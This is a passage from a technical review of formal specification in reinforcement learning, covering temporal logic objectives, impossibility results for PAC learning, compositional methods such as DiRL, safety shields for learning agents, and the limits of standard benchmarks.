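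They also trained a physical Baxter robot to put a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula required the robot to avoid the table and the toaster, reach the slot, and keep its gripper closed until then and open afterwards. Training took 80 rounds of ten attempts, each attempt lasting about six seconds. They removed the toaster during training and treated its position as a penalised region. The resulting policy succeeded in all ten test trials. A policy trained with a hand-tuned reward never learned when to open the gripper.

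The method's score depends on the worst part of the task, so a part measured on a larger scale can dominate the others, and Li and colleagues had to rescale the parts by hand. A high average score also does not guarantee a high success rate. A policy that succeeds by a margin of 1 in half of its runs and fails by 0.2 in the rest averages 0.4, while one that always succeeds by 0.1 averages only 0.1.

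### Why no discount factor is always right

The difficulty of choosing γ or λ extends beyond these schemes. Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that must eventually reach a goal and has two actions to choose from. The first takes it to the goal at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it stuck forever. The second takes it to a waiting state, from which it reaches the goal with a small probability e at each step. The second action is better for this objective because it always succeeds in the end.

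Now suppose the agent earns 1 for every step it spends at the goal. The values of the two actions are

first action: γ / (2(1 − γ))

second action: eγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γe))

With e = 0.001, the average wait is 1,000 steps, and the values are as follows.

| Discount factor | First action (succeeds half the time) | Second action (always succeeds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 8.9 |
| 0.999 | 499.5 | 499.3 |
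| 0.9999 | about 5,000 | about 9,090 |

The second action has the higher value only if γ is greater than 1/(1 + e), which here is about 0.9990. A designer who chooses 0.9999 to be safe gets the right policy for e = 0.001 but the wrong one for e = 0.00005. Giving the reward only once, on arrival, doesn't help, because it scales both values by the same factor.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that designing a better reward cannot solve this problem. For some sets of states and actions, every discounted reward function selects the wrong policy for "eventually reach the goal" under some transition probabilities. This holds even if the reward depends on the whole history, so a reward machine cannot solve the problem either. The result is compatible with Bozkurt and colleagues' finding that a suitable discount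 factor exists for each environment, because that factor can differ between environments.

Averaging the reward over all steps, instead of discounting it, removes the preference for early success. Alur and colleagues gave a two-state reward machine that handles "eventually" and "always" correctly with averaging. They also proved that no reward machine defined only on labels can do the same for "infinitely often" in every environment, because the average rises with the event's frequency, while satisfying the formula doesn't depend on frequency. They left open whether a reward machine built for a particular set of states could succeed. Le, Wagner and colleagues later proved that it can, in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation to Average Rewards* (2024). An agent that learns forever can therefore approach the best policy for any LTL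 formula, but there is no general limit on how long this takes.

### The proof that no PAC algorithm exists

A PAC guarantee would provide such a limit. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm calculates a number of steps N from these and the size of the environment. After N steps, the value of its policy must be within ε of the best value with probability at least 1 − δ. N cannot depend on the transition probabilities, since they are unknown. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

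They rely on the fact that a small error in the estimated probabilities causes only a small error in a policy's value. Littman and colleagues showed that LTL lacks this property, which researchers call robustness (different from the robustness degree above). Suppose a machine must keep running forever. If its chance of continuing at each step is exactly 1, it satisfies "always running" with probability 1. If the chance is 0.999999, it will eventually stop, so the probability is 0. An agent that has watched the machine run for 10,000 steps cannot tell which case it is in. The same uncertainty arises in Fu and Topcu's algorithm when its data include no transition out of a state, and their program then occasionally restarts from a random state.

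*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) turned this into a general proof. It starts with two environments, each with three states: a start state, a goal and a trap. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and action 2 leads to the trap with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second environment, the two actions are swapped. The agent does not know which environment it is in, and its task is to reach the goal eventually.

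The best policy succeeds with probability 1 in either environment, since the agent can repeat the right action until it works. But a policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, because the same actions that take the agent to the goal in one take it to the trap in the other. So for any tolerance below one half, no policy is close enough to the best in both. Until the agent first leaves the start state, everything it has seen is equally likely in either environment, so in one of them it has at most an even chance of choosing a policy that is close enough.

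The probability of seeing no exit in N steps is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The probability of failure in the worse environment is therefore at least half of that. A PAC guarantee requires ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, which gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 16 steps if p = 0.1, 1,609 if p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. All these environments have three states and two actions, so a PAC algorithm would have to use the same N for every p, and it would fail whenever p is small enough for that N. A simulator does not help, because the proof also covers algorithms that can sample any action from any state.

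Discounted rewards avoid the problem because very slow success is worth very little. With γ = 0.99, p at one in a million and a single reward of 1 at the goal, the right action is worth only about 0.0001, so an agent that chooses wrongly loses almost nothing. The PAC guarantee for discounted rewards holds partly because discounting gives the distant future almost no weight.

Yang and colleagues extended the argument to every formula for which no fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it is true. For each such formula, there is a loop that makes it true or false if repeated forever, but a later event can reverse the result. For example, "eventually reach the goal" is false if the agent waits forever but true if it ever arrives, and "never enter the trap" is true unless the agent enters it. They labelled the three-state example to match the loop and the later event, which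 reduced each of these formulas to the case they had already proved. Alur and colleagues independently proved the result for "always" and noted that their proof can be adapted to "eventually".

Yang and colleagues proved that PAC algorithms exist for all finitary formulas and no others. They call a formula finitary if a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether it holds. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is finitary, unlike "reach the goal."

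They also ran the methods of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues on the three-state example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. For a given p, all of these methods succeeded with enough samples, but the proof means that a user cannot know from the sample count alone when to stop.

### What extra knowledge makes possible

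The proof depends on the agent knowing nothing about p. If an engineer can guarantee that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, then in the three-state example 161 steps are enough for δ = 0.1. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues gave a general algorithm based on such a minimum in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes Using Learning Algorithms* (2014). An engineer may be able to supply this minimum for a board game or a machine with known failure rates, but doing so is much harder for a robot in a busy street, where the events that matter most may be the rarest.

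The number T in Fu and Topcu's algorithm is another kind of extra knowledge. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi's *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2024) uses a related quantity, the ε-recurrence time, which measures how quickly a policy settles into satisfying the formula. Their algorithm covers all of LTL, including tasks such as patrolling forever, and the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with the recurrence time and the other parameters. This result does not contradict the impossibility proof, because in the three-state example the recurrence time grows without limit as p shrinks.

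An algorithm can also report how well it has done instead of guaranteeing a result in advance. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger took this approach in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019). The user sets a time budget and gets back a policy and a bound on its error. In the worst case the bound is 1, which is uninformative, but the user can see this and let the algorithm run longer.

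Littman and colleagues changed the meaning of the formula. In their logic, each temporal operator has a constant chance of expiring at every step, so "always running" becomes "running until the operator expires". If, at each step, the operator has a 10 per cent chance of expiring and the machine has a one in a thousand chance of stopping, the machine gets a value of about 0.99 instead of 0. Small errors in the estimates now have small effects, so learning is possible. However, the formula covers only about ten steps on average, so this machine gets an almost perfect value even though it is certain to stop one day. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* shows that such a change is enough if a program can approximate the objective's value to any precision from a finite part of the run.

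### Tasks with a deadline

Most practical training already runs in episodes with a time limit. For a task with a limit of H steps, Jothimurugan and colleagues give a simple reduction in which a run receives a reward of 1 at step H if it satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise. The expected reward then equals the probability of success. Discounting doesn't change which policy is best, because every successful run is rewarded at the same step and so discounted equally.

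The reduction needs memory to record progress and a clock to count steps, but it removes the theoretical obstacle. A practical obstacle remains, which is that rewards are still rare, as they were in the coffee task. If a task has five stages and an untrained agent has a 10 per cent chance of completing each, it will earn its first reward after about 100,000 episodes. The same form of reward is now common in training language models, where a test suite or proof checker supplies the 1 or 0. Those models start with enough skill to succeed sometimes, whereas a robot that starts with random movements may never succeed.

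One answer is to divide the task into parts. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2019) introduced SPECTRL, a language with four constructions: reach a region, do a task while staying in a safe region, do one task after another, and do either of two tasks. SPECTRL cannot express endless patrols, but it covers many robot tasks, and software can convert its specifications into rewards that measure partial progress.

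Rewards for partial progress can still mislead the agent. In one of the tutorial's examples, a warehouse robot must travel from room A to room B through either of two corners, C1 or C2, but C2 has no direct route to B. The robot gets the same reward for reaching either corner, so it may learn to go to C2 and get stuck.

DiRL, which Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues presented in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021), turns the specification into a graph. Each edge is a short task, such as "go from A to C1 without hitting an obstacle". DiRL trains a separate policy for each edge, estimates its success probability, and looks for the path whose probabilities have the highest product. If the robot reaches C1 with probability 0.9 and gets from there to B with probability 0.9, that path scores 0.81. Even if the robot always reaches C2, the path through C2 scores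 0 because the robot can't get from there to B.

The order of training matters because a policy that starts from C1 must be trained from the positions in which the robot arrives there. DiRL therefore works outwards from the robot's starting point, much like Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. It does not guarantee the best overall policy, since the best way to reach C1 may leave the robot badly placed for the next step.

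Jothimurugan and colleagues report that DiRL outperformed earlier methods on a simulated pick-and-place robot with fewer than 400,000 samples. In the warehouse, they compared it with the original SPECTRL method, the robustness reward of Li and colleagues, and two reward machine algorithms. Training runs lasted up to 4 million samples for a trip between two rooms and about 17.5 million for a trip through five. Splitting the task makes long specifications learnable, but even a simulated point robot moving in two dimensions needs millions of steps.

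A second answer is to train one agent on many formulas, so that a new task does not require new training. In *LTL2Action* (2021), Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues gave a neural network the formula as an input, along with the agent's observations. After each step, the program rewrites the formula to describe what remains to be done, so "coffee, then office" becomes "office" once the agent has collected the coffee. The researchers tested the method in a grid of letters and with a simulated robot that moves between coloured zones, on sets of up to about 10³⁹ tasks. The agent could follow many instructions it had not seen in training.

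Jackermeier and Abate's *DeepLTL* extends this to endless tasks. It translates the formula into a Büchi automaton and finds the paths through it that satisfy the formula. Each path becomes a sequence of conditions to reach and conditions to avoid, and the network learns to follow such sequences. The paper tests the method in the same letter grid and coloured zones, and in a two-dimensional world of overlapping coloured regions. Both methods train one agent for many tasks, which makes formulas more attractive to a team that needs a flexible agent but does little for a team with one task and a reward function that already works.

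### Whether a single number can express every goal

Supporters of numerical rewards can reply that the impossibility results concern discounting and unlimited time, and leave the reward hypothesis largely intact. Maximising the probability that a run satisfies a formula is the same as maximising the expected value of a number that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The hard part is dividing that number into rewards for individual steps.

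An example by Littman and colleagues shows how much depends on the choice of states. An agent must reach a goal without ever entering a bad state. One action always passes through a bad state for one step. The other avoids bad states with probability 1 − p but otherwise leaves the agent stuck in one forever. The second action is better for any p below 1.

With a discount factor of 0.8 and a penalty of r per step, being stuck gives a total penalty of r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r. The second action therefore has an expected penalty of 5pr, compared with r for the first. If p = 0.1, a penalty above 0.16 outweighs the lower chance of reaching the goal, and the agent chooses correctly. If p = 0.3, the second action has the larger expected penalty, and no positive r makes the agent choose correctly. One bit of memory solves the problem, because the designer can then apply the penalty only on the first visit.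 This supports a weak form of the hypothesis, in which the designer may add to the state any information the reward needs.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues showed that a reward for each step, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can express a goal if and only if the goal meets five conditions. They represent a goal as preferences between possible outcomes, including gambles. Four of the conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory: the preferences must cover every pair of outcomes, be transitive, vary continuously with probabilities, and not change when both options are mixed with the same third outcome. The fifth is that adding the same first step to two possible futures may scale the strength of the preference between them, but may not otherwise change it.

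Some reasonable goals fail these tests. A designer who wants the safest policy and uses speed only to break ties violates continuity, because no gain in speed compensates for even a tiny loss of safety. A designer who wants to keep the probability of an accident below 1 per cent, but does not care about reducing it further, has a preference about the policy as a whole that no average over runs captures. Abel and colleagues describe another such preference, in which the designer accepts any policy that uses a certain action in at least one state.

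Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating objectives in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and proved that LTL, reward machines and average rewards can each express objectives that the other two cannot. A formula for "deliver the coffee" gives a four-step delivery and a fourteen-step delivery the same value, so a designer who wants to trade speed against energy use needs numbers. The expressivity results give designers reasons to use formulas for some goals, but no general reason to replace rewards with them.

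### Whether the proofs explain low uptake

The impossibility results probably explain little of why most practitioners do not use temporal logic, because they apply to tasks without a time limit and most training has one. With a time limit, the coffee formula is finitary and has the same kind of guarantee as a numerical reward.

Practitioners also rarely insist on PAC guarantees. Neural networks trained on numerical rewards are widely used even though they generally lack them. Where guarantees exist, they can require too much data to be practical. Fu and Topcu's analysis requires each transition probability to be accurate to within ε/(NT), where N is the number of states. For the 108-cell office with T = 200 and ε = 0.05, this is about 0.000002. Few teams would collect enough data to reach that accuracy when an agent can learn the task in seconds.

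The timing does not fit well either. Numerical rewards were already standard when Littman and colleagues published their example in 2017 and when the general proofs appeared in 2021. Research on temporal logic objectives continued afterwards, including *DeepLTL* and the algorithm by Perez and colleagues. Alur and colleagues themselves observe that existing methods work well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning easier than the theory allows.

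The difficulties that remain when tasks have a time limit are more likely reasons that formal specification stayed marginal. A reward of 1 or 0 at the end is hard to learn from, and the methods that fix this add parameters to tune, policies to train or a graph to build. All of them still need a labelling function. Writing a reward by hand may take less effort.

The proofs matter more to teams that use a formula mainly to get a guarantee. "Never hit a pedestrian" has no natural time limit, and trial and error cannot guarantee it without some prior knowledge of the environment. These teams have to either supply that knowledge, for example as a model of which transitions are possible, or accept a guarantee that covers only a fixed number of steps.

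## Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield relies on a model of which transitions are possible. A program uses this model and a safety specification to work out in advance which actions are safe in each state. The shield then blocks all other actions during and after training. A team can therefore add a shield to an agent trained in the ordinary way. If the model is correct, the agent is safe even during its first random moves. A penalty in the reward can't achieve this, because the agent has to make a mistake before it can learn from it.

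### From circuits to learning agents

Shields were first developed for digital hardware. A circuit can be too complex for engineers to prove that it always behaves safely. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, proposed attaching a second, much smaller circuit that corrects any output that would break a rule. Their example is a set of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may depend on car sensors, pedestrian buttons and even the weather, but the shield enforces only three rules:

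- The two roads never have a green light at the same time.
- Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without both lights being red in between.

Bloem and colleagues' program produced this shield in a fraction of a second. It computes the shield from the rules, without using the controller's design, so the same shield works with any controller. They argued that shields can therefore succeed where a full proof is too difficult, as long as the list of critical rules is short.

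*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017, presented at AAAI in 2018) adapted the idea to learning agents. One of its examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and has to learn how to save energy without being told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. Building the shield doesn't require that information either, only the limits on the flow (1 to 2 litres per second in when the valve is open, 0 to 1 out) and the rule that the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow would add 6 litres.

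Nathan Fulton and André Platzer published a related method, justified speculative control, at the same conference. According to Könighofer and colleagues, Fulton and Platzer developed it independently for continuous settings and used a theorem prover for verification.

### How a program computes a shield

In their 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues explain the computation with a delivery drone that flies over a grid with numbered columns and lettered rows. A southwest wind can push the drone off course, so the command "north" in cell 4A takes it either to 4B or diagonally to 5B. The safety property is that the drone never hits a building.

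To give an absolute guarantee, the program ignores how likely each gust is. It models a game in which the drone chooses a command and an opponent then chooses whether the wind blows. A cell is dangerous if the opponent can force a collision from it. The program lists these cells by searching backwards from the building. In each round, it adds every cell from which each available command could lead to a collision or to a cell already on the list. It stops when a round adds no new cells.

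Suppose the building fills cells 5A to 5D, there are no other obstacles, and the drone can fly only north or east. The search then goes as follows.

| Round | Cells added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5A, 5B, 5C, 5D | The building is here |
| 1 | 4A, 4B, 4C | A gust can turn either command into a collision |
| 2 | 3A, 3B | A gust can push the drone into 4B or 4C |
| 3 | 2A | A gust can push the drone into 3B |
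| 4 | none | Every remaining cell has at least one safe command |

The shield permits a command only if none of its possible results is on the list. In cell 1A it allows "north", which leads to 1B or 2B, and blocks "east", which could lead to 2A. The building is still four columns away at that point, but after three gusts it would be too late to avoid the building. The search takes time proportional to the size of the game, so it is fast on a small grid.

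This kind of shield never lets the agent reach an unsafe state, and it blocks only actions that it can't safely allow. It therefore doesn't change the behavior of an agent that already acts safely.

There are two ways to connect a shield to an agent. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. This is easy when the learning algorithm has a "masked" version that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as several popular ones do. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. This works with any agent, including one that has finished training, but during training the reward can be credited to the wrong action. If the agent chooses "east" and the shield substitutes "north", the algorithm should credit the resulting reward to "north". Alshiekh and colleagues also considered crediting it to "east", or giving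 "east" a penalty. With either alternative, the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on.

A shield of this kind does not make the agent finish its task, since a drone can avoid hitting buildings by hovering forever. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep the task possible, for example by stopping the drone from draining its battery before it arrives, but the agent must still learn to reach its destination.

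### Allowing a small risk

Shields often cannot guarantee safety absolutely. If a sensor can fail at any time, a worst-case analysis must include that failure, which may leave the shield with no safe action to allow. Probabilistic shields therefore allow an action if its risk over the next h steps, called the horizon, is below a threshold ε. The horizon is finite because an event with even a tiny chance at every step will almost certainly happen eventually.

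The risk of action a in state s is

risk(s, a, h) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and risk(s′, h − 1) is the risk of the safest action available there. Unsafe states have a risk of 1.

If gusts occur 5 per cent of the time in the drone example, flying north from 4C has a 5 per cent risk of collision, and flying north from 4B has a risk of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75 per cent. In 3B, only two gusts in a row cause a collision, so the risk is 0.25 per cent. The risk of flying north from 3A is 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.0975, or about 0.7 per cent, while flying east has a risk of about 14 per cent. With a threshold of 3 per cent, the shield lets the drone fly north from 3A, a cell that the absolute version classified as dangerous.

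However, the shield applies the threshold to each decision separately, so the risks can add up. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent chooses at each of four steps between a safe action A and an action B that has a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The designer wants to keep the total risk at or below 10 per cent. The shield allows B at the first step because the agent can still meet this target by choosing A from then on. It allows B at the other three steps for the same reason. An agent that always chooses B has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

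A shield could keep a record of past risks and allow B only once. The article describes such methods as conservative and hard to compute, and accepts the weaker guarantee instead.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that no shield can fully solve this problem. Suppose an agent is equally likely to enter either of two rooms. Each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the designer allows a total risk of 50 per cent. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one room, whichever it is, stays within the limit, while one that would take it in both dies for certain. When an agent proposes the fatal action in one room, the shield has no way to determine what it would have done in the other. If the shield allows the fatal action in both rooms, an agent that would take it in both exceeds the limit, but if it blocks the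 action in either room, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit.

A designer therefore has to give up some safety or some freedom. Heck and colleagues tested several compromises. A shield that assumes the worst about what the agent would have done elsewhere keeps the total risk within the limit, but in practice it permitted no more actions than an absolute shield. When the shield assumed the best instead, it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. Their most promising version starts strict and permits more actions as it observes the agent, checking each time that the total risk stays within the limit. It may need a large record of past behaviour before it becomes permissive.

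### What the experiments found

Könighofer and colleagues report two demonstrations with the drone. In the first, a second drone shared the grid, and the shield was designed as if that drone were trying to cause a collision. The learning agent received a reward for delivering the package, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step. Over five runs, the shielded agent never crashed and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, but after many collisions.

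In the second demonstration, each cell has a 5 per cent chance of a gust and the shield looks 20 steps ahead. The researchers compared thresholds of 0, 3 and 5 per cent with no shield. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. With no shield, the agent learned a short, narrow and risky route. With a threshold of 0, it took a long detour around the building and earned less reward. The agents with thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent learned fastest and earned the most. A shield can thus improve performance as well as safety, but forbidding all risk may reduce the agent's reward.

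Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) tested shields on larger problems in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. One was the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. The researchers estimated how the ghosts move by observing them in small mazes, then computed the risk of each move over the next ten steps. Their shield compares each action with the safest one available instead of using a fixed threshold, so it always allows at least one action. The agent earned 10 points per dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 for being caught. The table shows averages over 300 training games.

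| Maze and ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 10 minutes | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 18 minutes | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 61 minutes | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 5.5 hours | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but in the largest one the agent never won a game. Several ghosts can take more than ten steps to surround the player, and by the time the shield detects the danger there may be no way out. The unshielded agent was also a weak baseline, because it used a simple learning method with three hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest dot, and trained on only 300 games.

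In a second test, a forklift collected packages in a warehouse while avoiding other forklifts. Without a shield, it completed 16 per cent of its runs. Shielding the two crossings nearest the exit raised this to 31 per cent, and shielding eight raised it to 71 per cent. Shielding more than eight made little difference, so a team may not need to compute a shield for the whole building.

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 of the Atari games that mainstream research uses as a standard benchmark. Examples include not letting the gun overheat in *Assault* and not missing every pin in *Bowling*. They tested seven trained agents, starting each game from 30 slightly different positions. All seven agents violated 24 of the properties, and only 4 properties held for every agent. Agents with higher scores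 tended to be safer, but none satisfied even half of the properties, so training for score had evidently not taught them to avoid some simple mistakes.

Nobody had a usable model of these games, so the researchers used the game emulator as the model. Before each move, their shield tries sequences of future moves in the emulator and blocks any move that has no safe continuation for the next five steps. With this shield, the two agents they tested satisfied all the properties that depend only on recent moves, with no further training. But with or without the shield, one agent violated 26 of the 43 properties from every starting position, and the other violated 21.

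Preventing many of these failures requires looking further ahead. In *Bowling*, the agent throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses the pins. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so looking five steps ahead can mean trying 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, sequences, and each extra step multiplies that number by up to 18. The shield usually tries far fewer, because it starts with the agent's own plan and most plans are safe. The agents' scores rose only slightly, which may explain why ordinary training had not removed the violations. A researcher judged on scores therefore gains little from adding such a shield.

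The labelling problem that affects reward machines also arose in this study. Some properties required code that found objects on the screen by pixel colour. The paper reports that writing this code took by far the most work and was the most prone to mistakes, even with graphics as simple as Atari's.

### The number of states

The most common objection to shields is that they don't scale because of state explosion, the same exponential growth in states that limited the early planning methods. A model that records the angle and speed of each joint in a five-joint robot arm has ten variables. If each variable can take a hundred values, the model has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, states. A computer that checked a billion states per second would need about 3,200 years to check them all, and storing one bit for each state would take 12.5 million terabytes.

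Könighofer and colleagues write that the best current methods can handle billions of states, and that real applications may need far more. The robot arm has 10²⁰ states, a hundred billion times as many as one billion. If each variable takes a hundred values, four variables give 10⁸ states, which these methods can handle, but five give 10¹⁰, which is already difficult.

One reply is that safety usually depends on only part of the state. A full model of Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man maze has to record whether the player has eaten each dot. Every dot doubles the number of states, which brings the total to about 10⁵⁰. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so the shield can ignore them, which leaves about 10¹² states. Ghosts more than ten steps away don't matter either, and the risk from each ghost can be calculated separately, so the researchers then divided the problem into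 pieces of roughly a million states each.

Leaving variables out of a shield's model helps most when a task has many variables but only a few affect safety. If only four of the robot arm's ten variables affected safety, its model would shrink to 10⁸ states. But collisions depend on the angle of every joint, and usually on the speeds too. A car has the same problem, because its shield must track the position and speed of each nearby vehicle or pedestrian.

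Another approach is to avoid listing every combination of values separately. Könighofer and colleagues cite several methods that do this for continuous spaces, including one that calculates which whole regions a machine could reach next. But the mathematics is harder, and their article lists the computing effort among the open problems. Shields are also difficult to build for agents that can observe only part of their surroundings, because some of the underlying problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case.

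A third option is a coarse model that covers only the safety rules of the environment, as in the water tank example. The game in that example had 602 states, although the real water level can take infinitely many values. Coarse models make shields more cautious, because the shield has to allow for every behavior the model does not rule out.

State explosion is therefore a good explanation for why few teams use shields on large problems. It doesn't explain why formal specification as a whole stayed marginal, because reward machines and most methods for temporal logic objectives avoid this problem and have stayed marginal too.

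### When the model is wrong

A shield can keep a drone out of any state that the shield's model marks as "collision", but Könighofer and colleagues point out that it cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly. If the camera misses a power line, the shield will not stop the drone from flying into it.

Wrong probabilities can also make a shield allow unsafe actions. In the drone example, flying north from 3A had a risk of 0.7 per cent with gusts 5 per cent of the time. If gusts really occur 10 per cent of the time, the risk is 2.8 per cent. Doubling the gust rate makes the risk almost four times as high because most of the risk comes from two gusts in a row. With a threshold of 1 per cent, a shield that assumes the 5 per cent rate would allow this move when it should block it.

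This limit is especially awkward for reinforcement learning, whose main attraction is that the agent can learn without a model. Supporters reply that a team often knows the dangers of an environment better than the best way to act in it. The engineers of the water tank know the maximum inflow from the pipe's specifications, even though they don't know the most efficient schedule. This reply is fair for machines with known physical limits, but weaker where the danger comes from people, whose behaviour has no such limits. It is weaker still for proposals that would need a model of much of the world to guarantee the safety of general AI systems.

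Some researchers have tried to learn the model from data. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with DreamerV2, a neural network that learns to predict what happens next in a game. The agent can then look ahead in games where it has no access to the emulator. The guarantee becomes approximate, with bounds on the probability of correctly predicting a violation. The agent also has to experience some danger before the network can predict it.

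Others try to repair the specification when the model turns out to be wrong. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, and must be off when there is methane, because a spark could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

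Their program monitors the assumptions while the agent runs. When one fails, it pauses the agent, weakens the assumption to match what has happened, and checks whether a shield is still possible. If not, it also weakens one of the rules. The program uses a restricted form of temporal logic called GR(1) because computing a shield then takes polynomial rather than doubly exponential time. In tests on the mine pump and the Atari game *Seaquest*, agents with this shield always followed the repaired specification and earned close to the maximum reward.

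The changes are readable, so an engineer can see which rule the program relaxed and why. But the repair starts only after the assumption has failed, which may be too late if the first failure causes an explosion. And when methane and high water occur together, the program has to weaken a rule that the designer considered essential, which is part of the reason the agent complies perfectly with the new specification.

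### Shields outside the laboratory

Könighofer and colleagues write that researchers first used shields in computer games and have only recently applied them to robotics and autonomous driving. They cite a 2021 robotics paper on controlling a continuum manipulator, a flexible arm that bends along its whole length, and a 2022 driving paper on planning around people. They call this work "the first steps" towards real-world use and name no commercial product or public service that runs a shielded agent.

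Part of the reason may be that there is little demand for shields so far. Rieder and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning still has limited use in safety-critical systems, where a guarantee would be most valuable. In a game or a simulator, a crash does no harm and the agent can try again. Teams that do want safer behaviour can write an override by hand, such as a rule that brakes when an obstacle is close, or use constrained reinforcement learning, which limits unsafe behaviour on average and needs no model of the environment. Neither option gives the same guarantee, but both are easier to start with.

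A shield is also hard to inspect. Rieder and colleagues describe the usual form as a large lookup table that lists the permitted actions for each state without explaining them. Their software adds explanations as small decision trees. One might show that a robot must brake because an obstacle is less than five metres away. An engineer approving a system for use needs such explanations because the safety case depends on the shield and its model being right.

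Shields have become easier to build, at least for small problems. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool for a family of grid worlds that includes a slippery cliff above lava and a room with a pursuer. One command generates the model, so the user never has to write or read it, and the process fits into an ordinary Python training script that uses a standard learning library. The tool can generate the model because the software already contains the complete rules of each grid world. For a robot or a car, someone still has to write those rules and check them against reality.

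## Benchmarks and trial-and-error reward design in mainstream practice

Many reinforcement learning researchers never have to state a goal, because they test their algorithms on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks whose reward functions somebody else has written. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that reward design becomes a major factor only when a team builds something for a real application. People who do write rewards usually adjust the numbers until the agent behaves well, and language models can now do much of that work.

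### What the standard benchmarks supply

The Arcade Learning Environment, published in 2012, turns Atari games into tests for learning agents and bases the reward on the game's score. Another popular set of tasks runs in the physics simulator MuJoCo. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) lists the rewards for some of them. The reward for a simulated cheetah is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort, and an inverted pendulum gets 1 point for every step it stays upright. Meta-World has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Each task has a reward that guides the arm through its stages and a separate test of whether the arm succeeded.

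These suites let researchers compare learning algorithms, and Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that the field has benefited greatly from them. But a team with a better way of stating goals would find very little to improve in them. The goal in an Atari game is to score points, and the reward already expresses that. Meta-World counts an episode as a success if the success condition holds at any step, which in temporal logic is just F success. An agent that also obeyed extra rules would get no credit for doing so. The shielded Atari agents' scores, for example, barely rose.

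Few tasks in the standard suites need memory, so formal specification methods will probably show little gain on them. Research on these methods instead uses its own small environments in which history matters, such as the office grid, water world and DiRL's warehouse. Some papers reuse each other's environments, but no common leaderboard ranks reward machines, temporal logic methods and shields on the same tasks. Researchers who design tasks that need memory also invite the objection that they built the test to suit the method.

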